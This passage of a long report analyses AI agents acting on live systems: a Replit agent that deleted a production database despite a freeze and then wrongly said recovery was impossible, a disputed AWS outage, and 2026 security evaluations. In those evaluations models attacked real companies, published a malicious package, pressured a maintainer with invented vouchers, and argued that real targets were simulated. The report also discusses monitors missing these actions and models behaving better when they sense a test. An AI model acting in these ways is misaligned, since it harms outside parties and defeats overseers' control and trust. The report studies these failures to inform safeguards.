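Most of the uses that Utility Dive mentions, such as predicting outages, analysing drone data on vegetation and finding spare capacity for large customers, don't directly control the grid. The commission's definition of an AI system covers predictions, recommendations and decisions, so utilities would also have to list an advisory agent in a control room. The inventories would be most useful if utilities also stated which systems can act without a person's approval and who can change the model. Utility Dive doesn't say whether the order requires those details.

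It is unclear who would pay for an agent's mistake. According to Mondaq, people harmed by a failure at a power plant might sue the AI vendor over a defective product, or the plant's owner over careless testing or oversight. The owner's ordinary insurance may exclude losses from AI. A silent update would make such a case harder to settle, because the vendor would have changed the model and the owner would have kept using it without testing the new version.

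FERC has given a clearer answer for energy trading, where companies increasingly use AI to support power and gas trades. Its enforcement office included advice on AI in a report of 19 November 2026, which Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) summarises. A company remains responsible for market manipulation even if an AI system recommended or directed the trades. The office recommends that companies regularly back-test and audit AI-generated strategies, train their models to avoid manipulation, and keep the prompts and instructions used in training. Investigators may need those records to judge what the people in charge intended, and existing rules may already require some companies to keep them for five years.

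Back-testing, which applies a trading strategy to past market data, has much the same weakness as shadow mode, because past prices don't respond to the agent's trades. A manipulative strategy often makes money by moving the price, so a back-test could show it losing money on trades that would pay off in a live market. Rather than looking for profits, auditors would do better to look for suspicious patterns, such as repeated losses in one market that would benefit the company's position in another. They would also need to look beyond one company, since Mondaq warns that generators using similar models might coordinate their bids without meaning to.

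The recommendations aren't binding, although Baker Botts warns that ignoring them could count against a company in an investigation. The company is responsible for its trades whether or not it followed the recommendations, and whether or not anyone recorded a change to the software. If a vendor replaced a trading model overnight and the new one manipulated the market, the company would still be responsible for the trades.

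## Cloud and telecoms: software agents with access to live systems

Software engineers already let AI agents change live systems directly. A coding agent writes programs and can run commands on the computers that host them. In the cloud, where companies rent computing from a provider such as AWS, one command can create or delete a whole database or group of servers. Two incidents in 2025 raised the question of who or what is to blame when such a command destroys part of a live system.

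### A live database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from the coding platform Replit that builds apps from plain-language descriptions. He was making an app for members of SaaStr, the community he founded for software businesses. After nine days of work, the agent deleted a live database of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

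Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Its apps also used a single database for development and live data, which SaaStr admits it hadn't expected. The agent was therefore working in a test environment and on a live system at once, and a command that might have been harmless in a test destroyed real records.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it by hand. The Stack says Replit's introductory documentation already described how to return an app and its database to an earlier state. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on this. The agent also said it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty, but this is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible story about its own actions as easily as a wrong answer about backups.

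Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible" (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery, and a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. Replit first released the separation in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

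Replit's current documentation says that the agent can't modify the live database and, for most apps, can only read a copy of it. But when the user publishes a new version of the app, any changes to the structure of the development database also go to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a temporary copy to test them on, and waits for the user's approval, but a user in a hurry can still approve a change that deletes live records. If the agent has renamed a table and the user doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the live data in that table is lost.

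Older apps took longer to fix. Copying an app used to copy its database connection too, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his database.

### An outage that Amazon calls user error

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to see what they spend on cloud computing, reportedly stopped working for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1442*). The Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to a summary of the newspaper's account in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, engineers let Kiro make changes and it chose to "delete and re-create the environment". The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never published its internal report, according to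 TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

Amazon rejects this explanation and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that a person or program uses to act on AWS. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions. It did not affect computing or storage and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also says the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage is entirely false. A spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless users configure it otherwise, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

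Much of Amazon's reply is convincing. The company has logs that outsiders can't see. If a role lets a coding tool delete part of a live service by mistake, the role grants too much access, whether or not the tool uses AI. An ordinary script or a tired engineer could have done the same damage, and fixing the role protects against all three. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, which suggests that some engineers could previously get that access without a colleague's approval.

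But Amazon doesn't name Kiro in its published statement. It also doesn't say which command interrupted the service, whether an agent issued it, or whether an engineer approved it first.

### Whose error it was

Both explanations can be true. An outage like the one the Financial Times described requires both permission to delete the environment and a decision to delete it. If the engineers gave Kiro that permission and Kiro decided to use it, either tighter permissions or a different decision would have prevented the outage.

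Suppose a company has 1,000 roles and 20 of them are too broad. Engineers use each role for 50 repairs a year and choose a destructive command in one repair out of 5,000. The 20 overly broad roles lead to an outage about once in five years. Now suppose an agent takes over, does ten times as many repairs because each one costs less, and chooses a destructive command in one repair out of 500. The same 20 roles now lead to 20 outages a year.

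Correcting the roles would prevent all of these outages, so Amazon is right to start there. But a company with thousands of roles will always have some that are wrong. How much that matters depends on how often the agent makes a bad choice, and calling every such outage "user error" hides how often that happens.

The phrase makes more sense as a statement about responsibility. An engineer who gives an agent a powerful role takes a risk on the company's behalf and can't blame the software. But in this case the users were Amazon's engineers and the agent was Amazon's product, so the company is responsible either way.

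Companies can also set different permissions for an agent and the engineer whose role it uses. Microsoft notes that AWS customers can now write rules that distinguish requests made through AWS's connection service for AI tools from direct requests. A company could then let an engineer delete a server but block an agent using her role from doing so, as long as the agent has no other way to reach AWS.

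### Instructions and permissions

Lemkin's eleven warnings were instructions, which a language model receives as text along with everything else it reads. Instructions make a forbidden command less likely, but if the model issues one anyway, the database will run it. The database itself enforces permissions, so it rejects any command they don't allow, regardless of why the model issued it.

An instruction can work very well and still not be enough. If an agent issues 500 commands a day and breaks the freeze with only one in 10,000, it has a 36% chance of breaking it within nine days:

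1 − 0.9999⁴⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.36

A permission that blocks such commands would reduce the chance to zero, but only if somebody had set it correctly and the agent had no other way to reach the data. Neither condition is certain. The AWS role was misconfigured. In a post about their own repair agent, Microsoft's engineers say they found that an action they had blocked through one tool was still possible through another. They recommend enforcing limits outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't change them. The operating limits in the pump station's controller work the same way.

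Permissions are also too crude for some decisions. Microsoft's engineers had told their agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. Once, the logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut a machine down anyway because the situation resembled a past case in which this had been safe. Removing the agent's permission to shut down machines would have prevented the mistake, but also every correct shutdown.

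### What Microsoft's repair agent may do

The agent in that post is Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in Microsoft's cloud, Azure. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The agent's permissions illustrate how companies try to contain such agents and what gaps remain.

Azure SRE Agent has its own identity, separate from any engineer's account, so anyone reading the logs can tell which actions the agent took. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, this identity has no permissions until an administrator assigns it a group of resources. The administrator can then choose read-only access or broader access that allows changes.

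To make a change, a read-only agent can ask an administrator to lend it their permissions. The agent is then acting with a person's authority again, but the problem is milder because the permissions are lent for one operation and the agent reports who granted them. Read-only access carries risks too. Microsoft's engineers report that their agent found a customer's password or key during an investigation, quoted it in its findings and saved it to memory.

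Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* sorts commands by their effect:

| Type of command | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read | Runs at once |
| Change, in Review mode | Waits for an administrator's approval |
| Change, in Autonomous mode | Runs at once if the agent has permission |
| Delete | Blocked in both modes |

Blocking deletion is sensible, but other actions can also do damage. Restarting the wrong server can interrupt a service. One of Microsoft's examples of a change is a command that grants somebody a new role, and an administrator who approves it without reading it closely may widen the access of another user or program.

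Microsoft's *Run Modes* gives Review as the default for a new agent and recommends it for incidents in production, but an agent's incident response plan starts in Autonomous mode unless somebody changes it. An administrator who has given the agent broad rights and accepts this default may therefore have put it in closed-loop control of a live service without meaning to.

Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then letting it act alone in situations where engineers have always approved them. Google took the same approach at its data centres, starting with advisory mode and moving to closed-loop control. If the agent proposed the same kind of restart twice a day for three weeks and the engineers approved all 42, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would still be about 7%, or one wrong restart in 14. This bound assumes that the engineers checked each proposal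 properly.

Backups limit the damage when the other safeguards fail, but only if the agent can't delete them too. A company should keep them under a separate account whose credentials the agent never holds. Engineers also need to practise restoring them, so that they don't have to ask the agent whether recovery is possible. Even then, a backup can't restore data added after it was made. If a company copies its database at two in the morning and an agent deletes the original at five in the afternoon, the company loses fifteen hours of orders.

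### Releasing a change to 1% of servers first

Cloud engineers can also release changes in stages, a protection that most physical infrastructure lacks. They install a change on a few servers, measure what happens, and continue only if the results are good. This method works whether an agent or a person wrote the change.

Suppose a service runs on 10,000 servers, each handling 600 requests a minute, and 0.1% of requests normally fail. Engineers first install a change on 1% of the servers. If more than 0.5% of requests to those 100 servers fail over ten minutes, software automatically restores the old version. Otherwise, the change goes to 10% of the servers, then half, then all of them.

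If the change is faulty and makes 2% of requests fail, the 100 servers produce 12,000 failures in ten minutes, four times the threshold. If reversing the change takes two more minutes, the total reaches 14,400. The same fault on all the servers would have caused 1.44 million failures in those 12 minutes.

The first stage could miss a rarer fault, such as one that occasionally corrupts a record. If none of the stage's 600,000 requests corrupts a record, the 3/t formula gives an upper bound of one corrupted record per 200,000 requests. The full service handles 6 million requests a minute, so up to 30 corrupted records a minute would still be plausible after a complete release. If the engineers then run the change on 10% of servers for an hour without a corrupted record, the bound falls to one every two minutes. Engineers can collect this much evidence from a cloud service in an afternoon, but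 would need centuries to collect it from the pump agent.

Staged release can miss some faults regardless of the numbers used. A program that slowly uses up memory may run well for an hour and crash after three days. Cost Explorer could show customers the wrong bill without any request counting as failed. Staged release also depends on the first servers being separate from the rest. If all 10,000 use one database and the change deletes it, every customer loses service at the first stage, and restoring the old program won't bring the data back. Staged release would not have helped SaaStr, which had only one database.

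Operators can't run a test on 1% of a dam. They could open a gate by a hundredth of its range, but this would test only a small movement, not the larger one they may need in a flood. They also can't take back the water once it has gone downstream. The water utility is slightly better off because it has six stations, but it can't start with less than one station, or 17% of the system.

On a synchronised grid, generators turn in step, so a disturbance in one place affects the rest. Small trials can therefore be misleading. Suppose a grid can survive a sudden loss of 1,000 megawatts, and 1,000 battery sites of 5 megawatts each are due to receive new software that wrongly disconnects them whenever the grid's frequency dips. In a 1% trial, a dip disconnects ten sites, or 50 megawatts, and the grid hardly reacts. After full release, the next dip disconnects 5,000 megawatts at once and may cause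 a blackout. Engineers who watched the ten sites closely might catch the fault, but a threshold based on the grid's frequency wouldn't. In the cloud example, the harm from the faulty change grew roughly in proportion to the number of servers, so 1% of them could represent the rest.

Staged release also takes time, and a repair agent often works during an outage, when operators are reluctant to wait ten minutes between stages. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, a DevOps engineer, warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that an agent can make a wrong decision and then worsen the problem by acting further on it. For example, it might restart slow servers when the cause is an overloaded database, and the restarted servers might all reload their data from that database at once. Limiting how many servers the agent can restart in an hour would help, and the limit is easy to enforce with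 a permission.

### The evidence for Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's published figures for the engineering time it has saved with the agent are hard to reconcile. *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, put the total saving at over 20,000 hours by November 2025. When Microsoft opened the agent to all customers in 2026, it reported 35,000 incidents mitigated and over 20,000 hours saved every month. Another Microsoft post gives the same number of incidents but a saving of 50,000 hours over nine months, or about 5,600 a month. The monthly saving may have risen steeply near the end of that period, or Microsoft may have reported a total as a monthly figure.

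In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that the agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention. That could mean half of all incidents or only half of those in the best-performing service. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the engineers' post, which says that every change in production currently needs human approval. Both could be true if many of the incidents were false alarms or cleared up without a change.

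The more serious gap is that Microsoft doesn't report how often the agent made a wrong change, how many proposals engineers rejected, or how long similar incidents took without it. The engineers' account of their own failures is more useful for judging safety than any of the totals, though it gives no rates either. They are now building a separate check that scores each proposed action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is, so that low-risk actions can go ahead without approval. This would have been the right kind of check for the virtual machine, since two of the five pieces of evidence were missing. The engineers describe the check as the least settled part of the design.

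### Telstra's self-healing network

Mobile networks now run many of their functions as software on ordinary servers, so telecoms companies face similar choices. In March 2026, the Australian operator Telstra (2026) announced a trial in what it called a live telco cloud environment. An AI agent detected an unplanned hardware outage and moved important network applications to healthy machines in minutes, which Telstra says would otherwise take hours.

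The trial had two parts, according to Red Hat, one of the suppliers. In the first, a language model combined data from several manufacturers' equipment and helped human operators find the fault. In the second, the agent chose the remedy itself and passed it to a separate automation system. Red Hat says this system applies rules about which actions are allowed and records each action, so the agent doesn't decide alone what reaches the network.

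Moving an application to another server is a good first job for an agent because the company can keep spare servers ready, and engineers can usually move the application back if the agent has misread the fault. But ordinary software can also do this job. Dell, another supplier, acknowledges that operators already have self-healing systems based on fixed rules, but argues that the agent adapts better to unfamiliar situations. Testing that claim would require Telstra to compare the agent with such a system on the same faults, but it compared the agent only with manual work that took hours.

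Telstra reports one successful repair but doesn't give the number of attempts. It is unclear whether engineers caused the outage for the demonstration or whether the affected applications were carrying customers' calls. Red Hat illustrates the benefit with a hypothetical shopkeeper whose video stream survives a hardware fault. Red Hat nevertheless concludes that the trial proves a fully autonomous network is practical and achievable.

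Telstra's own executives have been more cautious, acknowledging in an undated article by the research firm ADAPT that the company still needed human oversight and had not achieved full closed-loop automation. According to the same article, Telstra's network produces about 100 million events a day. If an agent controlling the whole network made an unnecessary change in response to one event in a million, it would make 100 such changes a day. A single successful demonstration can't show whether an agent's error rate is above or below one in a million.

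## Security evaluations that reached real organisations

Telstra intended its agent to act on a live network, but in 2026 AI developers and a British government institute found that agents in their security tests had attacked live systems that nobody had meant to involve. These agents were general-purpose language models assigned to break into computers, not agents deployed in infrastructure, and the testers had deliberately switched off some of the usual safeguards. The testers kept detailed records, including what the models wrote before each action, so the cases give an unusually close view of how an agent treats a real system that it has reason to think is fake.

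### Six runs out of 141,006

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to live systems, affecting three organisations in total.

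The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information, the flag. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, had built the environments. Anthropic told each model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) points out that the environment contradicted the prompt.

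Agents attacked outsiders in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Only runs with an open connection could have gone wrong in this way, and Anthropic doesn't say how many had one, so we can't calculate the chance that an agent with such a connection will attack an outsider. The six runs also aren't independent, since four were repeats of one exercise and hit the same company.

Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July, although the earliest dated from April. By 30 July it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The tests did not meet Ladkin's condition for using failure statistics, that somebody detects and records every failure, until Anthropic reviewed them.

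### How three models responded to real targets

Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. When it couldn't get the flag from the intended target, it found the real company's website and attacked that. In all four runs the model eventually wrote that the system was real, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but it didn't stop in any of them. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

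Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. It had earlier written that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the systems' 2026 date, which was correct, as a sign of staging. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI removed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

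The third model, an internal research model, lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched for the target elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, wrote that this company was outside the exercise, and stopped.

The newest of the three models was the only one to stop by itself. Anthropic warned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. Each model had faced a different exercise and different evidence. The pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but Anthropic wanted more tests before concluding that they did.

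In September, Anthropic reported that it had replayed the research model's run from the moment the model recognised the company. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If its chance of stopping were the same and independent in every later stretch of ten actions, it would have needed about 120 more actions to have a 50% chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

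### A fourth incident and a much larger search

Anthropic's first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. In August, while collecting records for outside reviewers, the company found a fourth incident among them. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work, and it tried the command seven more times. Eventually it broke into an outside party's machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information.

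Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. This makes it less likely that such failures are common, but four known cases are a small test of how well the search finds incidents. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

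METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic initially lasts eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

In August, OpenAI said that a misconfiguration in one of Irregular's test environments had also let OpenAI models reach the public internet, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*. The website Noqta reports that one model mistook a real website for its fictional target, which had the same name, then broke in and used credentials it found there. This closely resembles the Opus 4.7 incident, though Noqta doesn't say whether it was the same exercise. Irregular told OpenAI that it had resolved the problems and added safeguards.

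### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The harness is the software that runs the model during a test, and alignment here means a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. This explanation relied on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation, so the models seemed to have attacked real systems by honest mistake.

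By September, Anthropic regretted relying only on what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

To test for bias, the researchers took the results that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the task. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, so the model could evidently recognise them. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said that it was dealing with a real system in only about 1% of its actions.

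The researchers also replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When they strengthened the signs of a real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the stronger signs.

| Model | Change to the replay | Effect |
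|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet is real | Little change in what it did |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the server is on the public internet | Never published by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company has existed for years | Acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
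| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Acted in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Acted in none |
| Research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | Stopped in none, compared with 5.5% before |
| Research model | A statement, added to its own reasoning, that the target is real | Stopped in all |

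Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, so more evidence made no difference. The problem was that it did not doubt its permission. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it answered yes in 75% of cases. When they then asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that it had no authorisation.

These experiments have weaknesses. Each replay begins with a record of the model's earlier actions, which may encourage it to continue the same way, and Anthropic used other AI models to grade most of the results. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

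### The UK test that allowed internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. The institute had also turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities.

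AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks 122 times and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. The real difference between the models could be smaller, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

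In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the change and put pressure on the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases avoiding harm depended on someone's vigilance and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

The software developer Willison (2026), who quotes from AISI's technical report, was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions but, given that and the missing filters, found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. His explanation seems right for the attacks in general but accounts less well for the deception. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the technical report calls the Mythos 5 sequence the clearest case AISI had seen of sustained, potentially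 deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the summer's disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful new products. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, because it had no model to sell and was disclosing its own mistakes.

AISI thinks the difficulty of the task contributed to the agents going out of bounds. In some runs, an error in the instructions made it seem that no permitted solution existed, but agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions. AISI hadn't told them to leave people on the internet alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

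The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring designed for the test might have avoided most of the three-day delay.

### What models say and what they do

AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack on the open-source project in a simulation. In a long task, software periodically condenses the record of a model's work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers added to this summary as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real.

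With about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope when researchers asked about it. When they let it continue with the task instead of asking, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause harm. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

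Anthropic, by contrast, found that a single unambiguous line deterred Mythos 5. The results probably differ because Anthropic put its line in the latest result, while AISI put its edits in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A rule given at the start of a 30-hour task may therefore have little effect by the end, and an agent's correct answers about the rule beforehand are weak evidence that the agent will follow it.

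### Two opposite errors

An agent that mistakes the real world for a test may do harm that it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. Because the exercise was simulated, these rates don't show how often the models would do the same to a real company.

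Testers can also make the opposite error and trust an agent whose good behaviour comes from recognising the test. In the UK replays, the newest Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that part of the improvement came from its awareness that its alignment might be under evaluation, since models that write about this possibility generally don't attack. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

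Recognising a test can therefore make a model behave worse or better, depending on what it thinks the test is for. It may conclude that any action is acceptable if it takes the exercise for a test of hacking skill with fictional victims, but it is more careful if it suspects that its conduct is being tested. Testers who know only that a model recognised the test can't tell whether this made its behaviour look better or worse than it would otherwise have been.

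Suppose an agent would take a dangerous shortcut in 10% of real emergencies, but it recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The testers would see the shortcut in only 1% of their tests. Running 10,000 tests would give them a very precise estimate of that 1%, but the rate in real emergencies would still be ten times higher.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model wrote that it was in a simulation, partly because some models write this in real use too. This rule will be unfair to some models that would have behaved well outside the test, but that is the better mistake for an operator deciding whether to connect an agent to live equipment.

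### Realism against containment

Testers can't easily make a test realistic enough to measure an agent's abilities while keeping it distinguishable from the real world. If they cut off the internet, they may underestimate the agent, because it can't do everything a real attacker could. The missing connection is also a clue that the environment is artificial. But if they fill the test with realistic details, the agent has less reason to hesitate when it reaches something real. In July, Anthropic defended its models by arguing that security exercises often contain realistic targets, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence that an agent has left the exercise.

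AISI will now require a specific justification for internet access. It is also building controls that allow some network connections and block others, like those it already used in all its other evaluations. Testers could simply copy the approved tools into the test environment beforehand. They would no longer see which tools an agent finds for itself, but that seems a small loss compared with an attack on a third party.

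Both organisations are also adding live monitoring. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. An offline monitor, which uses an AI model to read transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the offline monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model hadn't written about the harm it was causing. It would make sense to judge an agent's actions without its explanations first, and then read the explanations separately.

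### An operational failure or an unsafe agent

There is a good case for Anthropic's original view. The connection was open, so the models didn't break through a barrier, and Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to say that they did not "escape". Anthropic had told the models that everything they could reach was simulated and had asked them to attack. It still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline. A working network barrier would have protected the outside organisations however the models reasoned.

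The argument on the other side is that a safe agent should stop when it is unsure. It doesn't have to be certain that a target is real. If p is the probability that it is, the agent should stop when

p × harm to a real organisation > cost of abandoning the exercise

In one replay, the researchers asked Mythos 5 for this probability, and it answered 5%. At 5%, stopping is right if the harm would be more than 20 times as bad as losing the exercise. That condition was easily met, because stopping would have lost some computing time and one test result, while the attack exposed a real company's database. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, Mythos 5 lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. At 1%, the harm would have to be more than 100 times as bad, but stopping was still right, even on the model's own biased estimate.

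However, an agent that stops at every small doubt isn't much use, and Anthropic had to weigh this before releasing Mythos 5. It trained one version partly on exercises that rewarded the model only for accepting that a task was impossible, and another version without them. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks this probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour.

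Both explanations are true, and both could be true of Amazon's outage too. The barrier deserves attention first because engineers can check it before a test begins, whereas nobody yet has a reliable way to check how an agent will behave after 30 hours on an impossible task. Anthropic took a similar position in its September assessment, where it treated the open connection as the immediate cause but said Claude should behave properly when other protections fail.

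Testers can also make it easier for a model to stop. In one experiment, Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised not to penalise it for using it. In every replay, the model used the command within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to end its task with a command that didn't work.

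### Lessons for infrastructure trials

Much of this applies only to agents built on language models. The pump agent that Patel and colleagues trained doesn't reason in words, so it can't reason that real pumps are simulated, but it would still need a barrier between the test and the live network. The lessons about reasoning matter more for systems like Microsoft's repair agent or the agent Fasha and colleagues propose for Jordan.

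Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack. But it simulated ordinary software and IT operations work in which the agent couldn't finish the task without probing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in about 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. An impossible task alone seems to produce some of this behaviour in some models, and an engineer could easily set one by accident, for example by asking an agent to restore a pump whose controller is switched off.

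The most useful lesson for a utility is to check that its test machines are separated from the live network, instead of relying on the vendor's description. An engineer can try to reach the live network from the test machine before each trial. Anthropic and Irregular were both experts in security, but they misunderstood each other about whether the machines were online.

Names need similar care because a digital twin normally uses the same labels as the plant, so "pump 3" exists in both. If the simulated pump 3 stops responding, an agent searching for it may find the real one, much as Opus 4.7 found the real company. Engineers could rename everything in the twin, but that would make it less realistic, so it would be better to withhold any credentials that work on the live system.

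An engineer could also tell an agent which systems it may touch, repeat the list during long tasks, and enforce it with permissions, instead of telling the agent that everything it can reach is simulated. The equipment in an advisory or closed-loop trial is real, so the agent needs to know what it has authority to do. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, says that safety increasingly depends on what authority an agent has and which of its actions need approval.

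The rule "stop when unsure" is harder to apply to a plant than to a security exercise. Abandoning an exercise does very little harm, but an agent that stops halfway through a switching sequence could leave the grid in a worse state than if it had finished. Engineers would have to decide in advance what stopping means at each step and make sure the fallback can take over from there.

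## OpenAI agents that reached a Medicare portal and other outside systems

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on health care broke into an Australian government server, although nobody had asked it to attack anything. The server belonged to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls the break-in possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agency did not know that its server had become part of an experiment, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell it.

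### What the agent did

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June (18 June in California), it got past the restrictions on the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

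OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or login details, or deleted anything. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor. That seems right, but the consequences depended on which server the agent happened to enter. This one hosted a statistics portal; an equally small change to a pump controller's settings could empty a tank.

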